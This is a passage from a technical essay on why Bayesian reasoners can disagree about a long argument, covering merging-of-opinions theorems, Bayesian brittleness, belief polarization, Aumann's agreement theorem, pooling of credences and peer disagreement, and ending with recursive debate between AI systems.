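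As with lemmas, the differences have to be in the same direction to produce a large gap. If chance decided which investigator gave the higher ratio for each document, the log-odds gap after 50 documents would typically be about 1.3 instead of 9.5. The large disagreement over the conclusion also depends on the investigators disagreeing about which side the documents favor. If one used a ratio of 1.1 and the other 1.2, they would reach odds of 117 to 1 and 9,100 to 1. The log-odds gap would be more than 4, but both would be over 99 percent sure that the company knew.

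Consistent differences of this kind are plausible because people rarely judge each document from scratch. Someone who thinks companies routinely write cautious memos will probably discount every cautious memo in the file.

### Whether enough shared evidence produces agreement

A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 seems to imply that such disagreements will end. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets it out for two people who watch the same stream of data indefinitely. Their starting probabilities may be very different, but neither person may give zero probability to anything to which the other gives a positive probability. Each person can then be certain that their predictions will merge in a strong sense. The largest gap between their probabilities for any event in the whole future of the stream, called the total variation distance, will shrink to zero.

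The theorem does not limit how long convergence takes, and it concerns predictions of the data, which are not always what people disagree about. Suppose the two investigators receive a stream of test results instead of documents. One thinks 52.4 percent of the results will be positive if the company knew and 47.6 percent if it did not, and the other thinks the reverse. Since both start at even odds, they always make exactly the same predictions about the results, so no result could show either of them to be wrong. Yet each positive result makes one of them more confident that the company knew and the other less. After 550 positive and 500 negative results, their odds are once again 117 to 1 in opposite directions.

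Certainty of reaching a consensus also depends heavily on the requirement that people agree about what is possible. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, replace this requirement with a weaker one. Under it, a person must be certain that they and the other person will either reach a consensus or polarize, but need not be certain of consensus.

Economists care whether learning leads to agreement because their models often assume a common prior, meaning that everyone starts with the same probabilities before any private evidence arrives. Robert Aumann's theorem on agreement also assumes this. A common justification for the assumption is that people with enough shared experience will come to agree anyway. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz question this in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016).

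In the usual model of learning, people know how the evidence relates to the truth. For example, they know that a signal will appear 75 percent of the time if a claim is true and 25 percent of the time if it is false. If they watch for long enough, they all find out which it is. But they never question these percentages, so if the signal appears 60 percent of the time, which should not happen in either case, they still become certain that the claim is true, because 60 is closer to 75 than to 25.

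Acemoglu and colleagues think real people would reconsider how reliable their evidence is as more of it came in. For example, nuclear residue at three sites in a country looks like strong evidence of a secret weapons program. But if inspectors then found residue everywhere they looked, they would start to doubt their instruments.

Their own model therefore makes each person slightly unsure about the frequencies. Everyone thinks every frequency is possible but puts nearly all their probability close to one value. As this uncertainty shrinks toward zero, each person becomes nearly certain that they will learn the truth. Even so, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every version of the usual model, there is some way of adding a vanishingly small uncertainty that makes both people nearly certain they will end up disagreeing substantially.

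In rough outline, their main example has one person who expects the signal to appear about 75.1 percent of the time if the claim is true, and another who expects 74.9 percent. Each is confident to within 0.05 percentage points, but leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that the signals are uninformative. Each therefore expects the true frequency to fall inside their own range and outside the other's, so that the other will decide the signals are worthless and return to their starting credence. If the starting credences were one-third and two-thirds, each would expect an average final gap of about 56 percentage points.

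This does not contradict Blackwell and Dubins, because the two people do come to agree about how often the signal will appear, even though they disagree about what it means.

The result may matter less in practice than it first appears, because the disagreement can take a very long time to develop. Reliably distinguishing a frequency of 75.1 percent from one of 74.9 percent takes more than 100,000 observations, and until then the two people have no reason to disagree. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that if the usual model would lead to agreement, people whose uncertainty is small enough will come close to agreement and stay there for any chosen length of time before they diverge.

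The result also depends on how people treat frequencies far from the one they expect. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve, which has thin tails, disagreement vanishes as the uncertainty shrinks. If the tails are fat, so that large surprises are not too improbable, some disagreement remains however small the uncertainty becomes, though it may be slight. Acemoglu and colleagues give a formula for one fat-tailed family, the Pareto distributions. With a tail exponent of 2 and even starting odds, people who expect frequencies of 75 and 70 percent end up about 1 percentage point apart, while people who expect 90 and 60 percent end up about 26 points apart. The dramatic version of the result occurs only when people are sure the frequency lies in a narrow range and treat everything just outside it as meaningless.

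### Bayesian brittleness

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) shows that two people whose models are arbitrarily close can see the same data, however much of it there is, and reach opposite conclusions.

They begin with a case where small differences between models barely affect the conclusion. A bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin at random and flips ten heads in a row, so the probability that it is the unfair coin is about 0.91. If the person had thought there were 100 coins, or if the fair coins were very slightly unbalanced, the answer would hardly change. When there are only finitely many possible outcomes, such as heads and tails, Bayesian answers are robust to small changes like these.

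Problems arise when measurements are on a continuous scale. Suppose someone wants to estimate the average of an unknown distribution of numbers between 0 and 1, and has a single precise measurement of about 0.5. Model A contains a range of possible distributions, some with most of their probability near 0 and others near 1. Model B is almost the same, but nearly all of its distributions have a very narrow gap around 0.5, where the probability is about a billion times lower. Only the few distributions most heavily concentrated near 1 have no gap.

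Before the measurement, both models give an estimate of about 0.5. Afterward, Model A's estimate is still about 0.5, but Model B's jumps to nearly 1, because under Model B a measurement inside the gap is almost impossible unless one of the exceptional distributions is the true one. A third model with different exceptions would give an estimate of nearly 0.

The models are close in the sense that no event has very different probabilities under A and B. Owhadi and colleagues measure this with the total variation distance, or with the Prokhorov distance, which also counts two distributions as close if slightly shifting the values of one produces the other. Narrowing the gap can make the distance as small as they like. Their general theorem requires only that the original model give very small intervals very small probabilities. If the measurements are precise enough, models within any chosen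 distance of the original can give answers across the whole range that the original allows.

This is consistent with Chan and Darwiche's limit, because the two results measure the difference between models in different ways. Any precise measurement is improbable, so two models can give it probabilities that differ by a tiny absolute amount but by a factor of a billion. People who compare their models by absolute gaps may therefore think they nearly agree when they disagree greatly about how probable the evidence they are about to see is.

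One objection is that nobody would hold Model B, because its gap sits exactly where the measurement fell, so someone would have had to design it after seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the usual way of testing a Bayesian analysis is to look for the worst alternative given the data, so anyone who rejects their examples for this reason must also reject that method. They also address the complaint that such models look unrealistic because they make the observed data so improbable. They argue that these models are not isolated cases, since the instability grows with the amount of data.

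To show this, they limit how far the models may differ on the probability of the data. They ask how likely an observation is to be at least 0.75, assuming only that the average is expected to be 0.375. Before any data arrive, the highest possible answer is 0.5. If every model must give the data the same probability, the highest possible answer stays at 0.5, but nobody can learn anything from the data. It rises to 0.8 if the models may differ from a reference model by a factor of 2 in either direction, and to 0.99 if they may differ by a factor of 10. If the factor applies to each observation separately, it compounds, which is also why the investigators with 50 documents ended so far apart. A factor of 1.1 per observation allows an answer above 0.999 after 50 observations.

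Owhadi and colleagues accept that their results describe the worst case, which is not the only measure of robustness. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), which quantifies the effect, adds that the problem is more general and does not seem to come mainly from Bayesian methods. The worst case is unlikely when two people argue in good faith, because neither has tailored their assumptions to evidence that has not yet arrived. It is more realistic to worry that small factors will compound, because that requires only a consistent difference in how the two people interpret each observation.

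### Evidence that moves people in opposite directions

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that two people can see the same evidence, each become more confident in their original view, and both be entirely reasonable. Psychologists have often treated this pattern as a sign of irrationality. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is.

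Nielsen and Stewart show that evidence pushes two people further apart in this way exactly when its likelihood ratio is above 1 for the person with the higher credence and below 1 for the other. Jern and colleagues work out when this can happen to people who agree on a network's structure and all its conditional probabilities, and differ only about the claims at the top. It can happen if, and only if, some background claim, such as who is playing white, affects the evidence by a route that doesn't pass through the hypothesis in dispute.

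Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. After reading both, supporters became more convinced that it deters crime, and opponents became less convinced. This could be rational, they argue, if each reader believed that researchers tend to find what they expect and that most experts disagreed with the reader. A supporter could then attribute the unfavorable study to bias and take the favorable one more seriously, and an opponent could do the reverse. This shows only that the readers could have been reasoning well.

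Jern and colleagues' simulations in *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009) found that polarization was fairly common among the Bayesian models they considered. David Freeborn's work, as he and his colleagues summarize it, goes further by showing that people with many connected beliefs can remain polarized, and can split into predictable factions, even when all of them update correctly.

A small disagreement about one background claim, however, cannot produce large polarization by itself. Jern and colleagues describe two doctors who must decide between two diseases. High cholesterol points to Disease 1 if the patient has low blood sugar and to Disease 2 if the patient has high blood sugar. Suppose a cholesterol test comes back high 90 percent of the time for those two combinations of disease and blood sugar, and 10 percent of the time otherwise. Both doctors start at even odds between the diseases,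 but one thinks there is a 52 percent chance of low blood sugar and the other a 48 percent chance. After a high result, their credences in Disease 1 are 51.6 percent and 48.4 percent.

Repeating the test barely changes how much the doctors disagree. Even after many independent high results, their credences only approach 0.52 and 0.48. Every result depends on the same blood sugar level, so the doctors still disagree about only one number, and Chan and Darwiche's limit applies. The investigators' disagreement could keep growing because they disagreed separately about each of the 50 documents.

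A large disagreement about a background claim can, however, suddenly produce an equally large disagreement about another statement. In an example that Nielsen and Stewart adapt from earlier work, two people give some claim credences of 0.1 and 0.9. They are about to toss a fair coin that has nothing to do with the claim. Both give a credence of 0.5 to the statement "either the claim is true and the coin lands heads, or the claim is false and the coin lands tails". If the coin lands heads, the statement is true exactly when the claim is, so their credences in it move to 0.1 and 0.9. If it lands tails, they move to 0.9 and 0.1. Either way, one toss takes them from agreeing about the statement to differing by 0.8, which is how much they already disagreed about the claim.

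Both people know before the toss that they are about to disagree, but neither can predict which way their own credence will move. Under standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present credence must equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later. Real people, however, can often predict the direction in which their choices will shift their opinions. *Rational Polarization* therefore argues that standard Bayesian models, including those of Jern and colleagues, cannot show this predictable kind of polarization to be rational. The objection does not refute Jern and colleagues' examples, but it limits how much real polarization those examples can explain.

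### Agreeing on the middle step first

If background claims cause the disagreement, it seems sensible to settle them before arguing about the conclusion. Freeborn and colleagues defend this advice with a model in which the evidence, E, bears on a middle claim, M, such as "the source is reliable", and M bears on the conclusion, P. Two people agree about how strongly E supports M, and about how probable P is if M is true and if M is false. They differ only in their starting credences in M, h and l.

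Let δ be the probability of P if M is true minus its probability if M is false. After updating on the evidence, the absolute gap on P equals the gap on M times |δ|. Since |δ| cannot exceed 1, the step from M to P never widens the gap. Freeborn and colleagues conclude that narrowing the starting gap on M "guarantees a proportional reduction" in the final gap on P, regardless of how strong the evidence is.

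The gap does shrink if the two people move toward each other, but in general it does not shrink proportionally. If the likelihood ratio of the evidence is L, Bayes' rule gives

gap on M after the evidence = L(h − l) / [(1 + (L − 1)h)(1 + (L − 1)l)].

The denominator depends on h and l as well as on L, so the same reduction in h − l can have very different effects unless L is 1, in which case the evidence is worthless. The table shows the effects when L is 9.

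| Starting credences in M | Starting gap | Credences after the evidence | Gap after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.50 and 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.90 and 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 and 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.50 and 0.79 | 0.29 |

How much a concession about the source narrows the final gap depends on who makes it, as well as how large it is. Two people who start at 0.1 and 0.9 halve their disagreement about the source if either one moves to 0.5. The final gap falls by 82 percent if the doubter moves, but by only 18 percent if the believer does. The figures would be swapped if the evidence counted equally strongly against M.

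A smaller initial gap can even lead to a larger final gap if the two people do not simply move toward each other. For example, a pair at 0.1 and 0.3 starts closer together than a pair at 0.5 and 0.9 but ends further apart. Proportionality does hold for M if the gap is measured in log-odds, because evidence whose strength both people agree on leaves that gap unchanged. Halving the gap before the evidence arrives therefore halves it afterward.

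The model also cannot produce the polarization that Freeborn and colleagues set out to explain. They open with the 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. Beforehand, 42 percent of Americans polled were unsure whom to believe. Days later, only 22 percent were unsure, while 73 percent of Democrats believed Ford and 74 percent of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. In the three-part model, M is either true or false and both people use the same likelihood ratio, so the evidence moves both in the same direction on M, and therefore on P. For them to move in opposite directions, M would need at least three possible values, or they would have to disagree about something else, such as what the testimony would have sounded like if it were false.

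## Theory: reasoners who take each other's views seriously

People who disagree about an argument often grant that the other person's probability estimates are reasonable, but this doesn't bring them closer together unless they also change their own. Two people who start from the same prior probabilities will eventually agree on the conclusion if they keep telling each other their honest estimates of it and revising their own in response.

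### Why people with a common prior cannot agree to disagree

The best reason to think that careful reasoners can keep small disagreements from growing into large ones is a theorem about people who start with the same probabilities, called a common prior. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two such people's credences in a claim are common knowledge, the credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the credences, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The theorem holds even if the two people have seen completely different evidence and neither knows what the other saw.

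In the proof, Alice's evidence sorts the possible situations into groups whose members she cannot tell apart, and Bob's evidence sorts them into different groups. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's credence in the claim is 0.99 and Bob's is 0.95. Then some set of situations is made up of whole groups of Alice's, and the claim has a probability of 0.99 in each group. Its probability across the set is therefore 0.99. But the same set is also made up of whole groups of Bob's, in each of which the claim has a probability of 0.95, so its probability across the set must also be 0.95. Under a common prior, the claim has only one probability across the set, so the two credences cannot differ.

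Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people think every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and the other tails, so their credences that the next toss will be heads are 2/3 and 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, a credence of 2/3 might come from one head in one toss or three heads in four. They may then still disagree after one exchange, but the theorem implies that they will keep revising until they agree.

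Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely situations, in which a claim is true in situations 1 and 4. Alice can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two, and Bob can tell only whether it is situation 4. In situation 1, Alice's credence is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each knows the other's number. Their disagreement can persist because Bob thinks they may be in situation 3, where Alice would not know whether his credence was 1/3 or 1.

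Approximate common knowledge is enough for approximate agreement. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) describes a result by Monderer and Samet, later refined by Neeman, that replaces knowledge with belief to at least degree p. If people with a common prior have this weaker kind of common belief about their credences, those credences can differ by at most 1 − p, or 5 percentage points if p is 0.95. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) proves related limits that also apply when people communicate through noisy messages.

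People with a common prior can agree on the lemmas and still disagree on the conclusion. Suppose two fair coins have landed, and someone has privately told Alice that they match. Alice and Bob both give each coin a 1/2 chance of showing heads, and this can be common knowledge. But Alice's credence that both coins show heads is 1/2, while Bob's is 1/4. Aumann's theorem would guarantee their agreement on that claim only once they exchanged their credences in it.

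### How much people have to say

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that two people with a common prior, each able to distinguish only finitely many situations, will reach agreement if they take turns stating their credences and revising them. For any number of steps, there is an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting credences until the last step, when they agree. Repeating a credence still conveys information, because it rules out situations in which the speaker would have revised it.

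*The Complexity of Agreement* proves that two people can agree within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. Aaronson had expected to find that the process could take impossibly long. To agree within 5 percentage points 90 percent of the time, two people need at most about 4,000 messages, ignoring a constant factor. This limit does not depend on how much they know, and it holds even if each message contains only two bits.

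Aaronson's limit does depend heavily on how close the readers need to be, so settling a long argument lemma by lemma takes a lot of discussion. Agreeing within 4 points on each lemma would leave the two readers of the 20-lemma argument no closer than when they started. To guarantee agreement within 5 points on the conclusion, readers who treat the lemmas as independent need to agree within a quarter of a point on each one. The limit for each lemma is then 400 times as large as it would be for discussing the conclusion directly.

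Real conversations rarely look like this. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob puts the chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 percent. Alice hears this and still puts it at 90 percent. If they share a prior, she should expect her reply to raise Bob's estimate to 90 percent on average, because his next estimate will take account of everything he can infer from her number. Few people expect a reply to have that much influence, and some forecasters have still disagreed widely after long discussions. Perfect updating is also hard to carry out. Aaronson gives a method for people with limited computing power to imitate it, but the computation required grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he acknowledges is not practical.

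### Agreement and accuracy

People can also agree without having pooled what they know. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that two people may settle on a different credence from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence directly, although they show that such cases are rare. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) describes games in which the problem is severe. One answer earns slightly more than the others if it is correct, so all the players favor it from the start and continue to agree on it. They earn very little, although players who combined their information well could earn nearly the maximum.

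People lose less information if they exchange probabilities instead of verdicts. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a chain of coin flips. In a version with three flips, Alice sees the first and third and Bob sees the second. The probability of a claim starts at 50 percent, then rises 20 points if the first flip is heads or falls 20 if it is tails. It then moves 15 points up or down depending on whether the first two flips match, and another 10 depending on whether the number of tails is even.

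Suppose the flips are heads, tails and heads. Alice starts at 70 percent, and Bob is at 55 percent after hearing from her. If they say only whether the claim is more likely than not, both say yes, and Alice learns nothing about the flip she cannot see. If Bob says "55 percent", she can tell that his flip was tails. She combines this with the third flip and gets the correct answer, 45 percent. Exchanging only verdicts leads to the wrong decision in a quarter of all cases.

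This works only if people report what they think. If a speaker politely moves an estimate toward the previous speaker's, the listener can draw the wrong conclusion about what the speaker saw. Shi and colleagues also tested language models that saw different parts of a maze and had to choose a route together. The models' stated probabilities were often no more useful than their choices alone, but correcting the probabilities for bias consistently improved the results.

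Other recent work replaces the common prior with a track record. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) points out that the older theorems require perfect updating from a correct prior that everyone knows, which is generally impractical to compute. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that each party's predictions are calibrated, so that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, even among just the cases where the other party has just made a particular prediction. A doctor and a computer model might, for example, discuss a new patient each day and later learn the outcome. Over enough days, they will agree within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds of discussion on all but a fraction δ of the days, and their final predictions will be more accurate than either party's first ones.

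A long argument could provide a similar record if people eventually learned which of its lemmas were true, but it takes many lemmas to tell a reliability of 0.95 from one of 0.99. If a reader who estimates 0.95 and a reader who estimates 0.99 were equally likely to be right at the start, 73 independent lemmas in a row would have to turn out to be true before the odds favored the more confident reader by 20 to 1.

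### What remains without a common prior

Economists often defend the common prior by arguing that people with the same information should have the same beliefs. Aumann acknowledges that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree, which might be evidence against this view. He does not find this conclusive, because someone can respect another person's intelligence and still suspect them of systematic bias.

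Disagreement still has some limits when people's priors differ. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* measures how far apart the priors are, starting from people's current beliefs. Many different priors may be consistent with one person's beliefs, so the method chooses one for each person, along with a compromise prior, to make the chosen priors as close as possible to the compromise. The "prior distance" is their average distance from the compromise, where each distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible situations. If two people's credences in a claim are common knowledge, they cannot differ by more than the prior distance.

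People's original priors may not matter. In one of Hellman's examples, two people start with different priors over eight possibilities. After receiving private information, they hold beliefs that both could have reached from the same prior, one giving each possibility equal weight. Their prior distance is therefore zero, so they cannot have a commonly known disagreement.

This limit is less reassuring when the argument is long. If neither reader of the 20-lemma argument has private evidence, their prior distance is 0.46, the same as the gap between their credences in the conclusion. The distance depends on every combination of lemmas that might be true, so differing by only 0.04 on each lemma is not enough to give them almost common priors.

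Unlikely events can also expose a disagreement that was almost invisible. Bach and Perea's *Agreeing to Disagree with Lexicographic Prior Beliefs* describes two people who are nearly certain of the same one of three possibilities. Alice gives the tiny remaining probability to the first possibility and Bob gives it to the second. If both learn that the one they expected is false, Alice becomes certain of the first and Bob of the second, and this is common knowledge between them, however close their priors were.

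The example still works when every possibility has a nonzero probability. If Alice gives the first two possibilities 0.0099 and 0.0001 and Bob does the reverse, they differ by less than one percentage point on each. After they learn that the third is false, Alice's credence in the first is 0.99 and Bob's is 0.01. Hellman's limit still holds, but the prior distance is now large because only the first two possibilities remain.

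Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how long people and AI systems would need to reach agreement without a common prior. For two parties and one question, his upper limit on the number of messages needed grows in proportion to the number of possible situations. Twenty true-or-false lemmas have more than a million possible combinations, and each further lemma doubles the number. He also proves that, for some sets of questions, any method needs communication at least proportional to the number of questions.

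Nayebi's proof that the parties will eventually agree assumes that as long as they disagree, their messages will keep giving someone new information. That assumption fails for two people with different priors and no private evidence, because they have nothing to reveal. Alice can say 0.99 and Bob 0.01 forever without either learning anything about which possibility is true.

### Where different priors come from

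The view that people are entitled to different priors is harder to defend than it sounds, Hanson (2006) argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, because people also have beliefs about how they came to have their priors. He defines a pre-prior as what a person would believe before learning which prior they would receive. He requires the person's actual prior to be what they would get by updating the pre-prior on who received which prior.

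Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Each must believe that their own prior would have favored a different answer only if that answer had been more likely to be true. Each must also believe that the other's prior is informative only to the extent that it varies with their own. If an astronomer thought the two could just as easily have had each other's priors, whatever the size of the universe, their priors would have to be the same.

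This makes it hard to defend a small difference that runs in the same direction across many lemmas. The confident reader may just be an optimistic person. Hanson notes that if genes influence optimism, siblings inherit those genes by chance, and nobody is more likely to inherit them because optimism is justified. A reader who accepts that explanation has no good reason to prefer their own 0.99 to the other's 0.95.

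Hanson's requirement is demanding, however. Most people think that if they had grown up in the Middle Ages, they would have held many false beliefs. To meet the requirement, they would have to view their priors differently, and believe that if they had received a medieval prior, the claims it favored would have been more likely to be true.

Aaronson also rejects the assumption of a common prior, though his own results show how much follows from it. He argues that people's priors are part of what makes them different people, and that understanding someone's perspective is very different from adopting it. Alice can calculate exactly what she would believe if she had Bob's prior without coming to believe it. In the same way, one reader can find the other's 0.95 plausible but still use 0.99.

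### Giving the other person some weight

If the confident reader calls 0.95 a reasonable estimate but goes on multiplying by 0.99, the result after 20 lemmas is still 0.82, and the cautious reader's is still 0.36. The gap shrinks only if at least one of them uses the other's number in the calculation.

Suppose each gives weight w to the other's credence in the conclusion and weight 1 − w to their own. If their original credences are p and q, the new ones are (1 − w)p + wq and (1 − w)q + wp. Subtracting one from the other gives

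new gap = (1 − 2w) × old gap.

If each reader gives the other's view a weight of 10 percent, the gap therefore shrinks by only a fifth. With equal weights, it disappears only if each gives the other's view as much weight as their own. If the weights differ, the fraction of the gap removed is the sum of the two weights. One reader can close the gap alone only by giving up their own view completely.

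They can also apply the weights to each lemma and then multiply. This has almost the same effect on the gap, as the table shows for 20 lemmas.

| Weight given to the other's view | Credences after weighting the conclusions | Gap | Credences after weighting each lemma | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 and 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.36 and 0.82 | 0.46 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 and 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.39 and 0.75 | 0.36 |
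| 0.25 | 0.47 and 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.44 and 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 0.40 | 0.54 and 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.50 and 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |

Partial weighting makes the disagreement smaller but does not stop it from growing along the argument. With a weight of 0.40, the readers differ by 0.8 percentage points on each lemma and 9 points on the conclusion. The gap still grows about elevenfold, as it did before they compromised.

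### Averaging the lemmas or the conclusions

Readers who give each other's views equal weight reach agreement, but they must still decide whether to average their probabilities for each lemma or for the conclusion. With 20 lemmas, averaging each lemma gives the conclusion a probability of 0.54, and averaging the conclusions gives 0.59. The choice matters much more with 100 lemmas. Averaging each lemma gives 0.97, and 0.97 to the 100th power is about 0.05. The readers' own probabilities for the conclusion are 0.006 and 0.37, which average about 0.19, almost four times as high.

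The two methods make different assumptions about what the readers are unsure of. Averaging the conclusions assumes that one reader is right about the whole argument, and that each is equally likely to be that reader. There is then a 50 percent chance that every lemma has a reliability of 0.99, which makes success fairly likely even with 100 lemmas. Averaging each lemma assumes that each reader has an equal and separate chance of being right about every lemma, so the cautious reader is almost certain to be right about many of them.

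If the readers differ because one is generally too optimistic, it makes more sense to average their conclusions. If each has special knowledge of some lemmas, it is better to average lemma by lemma, and better still to give each reader more weight on the lemmas they know best.

Averaging by lemma can also disturb an existing agreement. Suppose a conclusion requires two independent lemmas. One person gives them credences of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, so both give the conclusion 0.09. Averaging their credences in each lemma gives 0.5 for both lemmas, which raises the credence in the conclusion to 0.25.

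When every lemma must hold, readers who use the geometric mean get the same result whether they average their credences in the lemmas or in the conclusion. The geometric mean of two credences is the square root of their product, and for the 20-lemma argument it gives 0.54 either way. But it can give a claim and its denial credences that do not add up to 1. If two readers have credences of 0.95 and 0.99 in a claim, the geometric mean is about 0.970 for the claim and about 0.022 for its denial.

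### Carrying a range through

The readers could instead admit that they do not know how reliable the lemmas are. Suppose both think that all 20 lemmas have the same reliability, that it could be anywhere from 0.95 to 0.99, and that every value in this range is equally likely. For each possible reliability r, the probability that all the lemmas hold is r²⁰. The average over the whole range is

(0.99²¹ − 0.95²¹) / (21 × 0.04),

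or about 0.56. Both readers report this number, and both can add that the answer would be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.82 if they knew the reliability exactly.

| Number of lemmas | Average each lemma | Average the conclusions | Carry the shared range through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The readers agree here because they use the same range and the same weights within it, which amounts to a common prior about reliability. Using a range alone would not be enough. If both considered only the values 0.95 and 0.99, but each gave their own value a 75 percent chance, their credences in the conclusion would be 0.47 and 0.70, the same as if each had given the other's conclusion a weight of 0.25.

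If the readers use a range, checking some of the lemmas also changes their credence in the others. They think the lemmas share one reliability, so each lemma that holds makes the higher values in the range more likely and raises their credence in the rest. With a fixed 0.97 for every lemma, checking one would not change their credence in the others.

### Whether a peer's disagreement should change your mind

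Philosophers disagree about how much weight a person should give to the opinion of someone equally well placed to judge. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, describe the usual idealization, in which two "peers" have the same evidence and are equally good at interpreting it. Brössel and Eder, in *Disagreement*, take a standard example from David Christensen. Two friends who split restaurant bills have been right equally often in the past. Tonight, one calculates that each owes $43, and the other calculates $45.

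Conciliatory philosophers, including Christensen and Adam Elga, think both friends should become less confident. On the equal weight view, each should treat the other's answer as being as likely to be right as their own, which many take to mean averaging their credences. Otherwise a person could dismiss any peer just for disagreeing. Christensen therefore holds that people must judge whether someone is a peer independently of the claim in dispute.

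Thomas Kelly originally defended the steadfast view, which allows people to keep their credences when a peer disagrees. He argued that people should believe what the original evidence supports, and that a peer's opinion is not a further reason to believe or doubt the claim. The steadfast view is easier to accept if the same evidence can justify more than one attitude. Feldman and Warfield use the name "uniqueness thesis" for the opposing view that a body of evidence justifies exactly one attitude to any claim.

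A long argument raises a problem for both sides. Giving the two readers equal weight seems to require a credence of 0.97 in each lemma and 0.59 in the conclusion. If the lemmas are independent, these credences are inconsistent, because the probability that 20 lemmas all hold is then 0.54. A conciliatory reader can keep both credences by no longer treating the lemmas as independent. If each reader is equally likely to have the right credences for all the lemmas, each lemma that holds is evidence that the more confident reader is right. The probability of the next lemma then rises from 0.97 at the start to 0.977 after 19 have held, and the probability that all 20 hold is 0.59.

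For a steadfast reader, the difficulty is that a little permissiveness about each lemma can allow a lot about the conclusion. The evidence for a single lemma could plausibly justify a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.99. But if this holds for all 20 lemmas, one reader may justifiably think the conclusion is probably false while another thinks it is probably true. Someone who finds that unacceptable must either deny that the evidence is so permissive about each lemma or explain why readers may not consistently choose the lower or the higher value.

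Kelly has since defended a "total evidence view", under which a peer's opinion counts as evidence alongside everything else. The resulting credence can fall outside the range of the two original opinions. Suppose both readers began at even odds on each lemma, and independent evidence then moved one to 0.95 and the other to 0.99. Combining their evidence multiplies odds of 19 by odds of 99, which raises each lemma to 0.9995 and the conclusion to 0.99. Averaging would have left the conclusion below 0.60. So before compromising, the readers need to find out whether they have seen different evidence or are interpreting the same evidence differently.

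Elga argues that a rule of always conciliating, or moving toward a peer's view, is incoherent because it would require its followers to move away from the rule itself whenever a peer rejected it. He therefore exempts disagreements about how to handle disagreement. A dispute over whether to pool by lemma or by conclusion is a disagreement of this kind.

Elga adds that people who differ on many allied issues may not count each other as peers. Two people who disagree about abortion, for example, often disagree about the moral and factual questions the issue depends on, so each may think the other has a poor record on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) also notes that you may think a colleague is as likely as you are to judge a claim correctly, but be so sure of the claim that you would conclude the colleague was wrong if they disagreed.

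Denying that the other reader is a peer is harder to justify when the disagreement consists of many small differences. A common way to score a prediction is to square its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Each reader expects the other's penalty on a lemma to exceed their own by the square of the gap between their credences, or 0.0016, which is hardly a reason to deny that someone is a peer. On the conclusion, the expected difference is 0.21. Each reader can therefore regard the other as a peer on every lemma and as badly mistaken about the conclusion. But if the confident reader gives the other's view equal weight on each lemma because they are peers there, the confident reader's credence in the conclusion falls from 0.82 to 0.54.

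## Theory: debates that split a claim into subclaims

Debate is meant to settle a long argument by checking one small part of it. This works if the debater who is right can find a false part. If neither debater can, the outcome depends on small differences in how likely they think each part is to be true, and the rules have to limit how much those differences can grow.

### How one subclaim can settle an argument

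Irving and colleagues proposed a kind of debate that theorists call recursive, because Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob disputes one, and she splits that one in turn, until the judge can check what is left. If Alice's original answer is wrong, at least one of her answers about the subclaims must be wrong too, because correct answers would combine into a correct one. So as long as Bob can always spot the error, the debate will end at a false statement that the judge can check. If Alice is right and tells the truth throughout, Bob has nothing false to point to.

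The halving that settles a dispute over a count of primes can also settle arguments that seem impossible to shorten. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a deterministic simulation that takes a million steps. If she repeatedly gives the simulation's state at the midpoint of the steps still in dispute, about 20 halvings narrow the disagreement to a single step, which the judge can work out.

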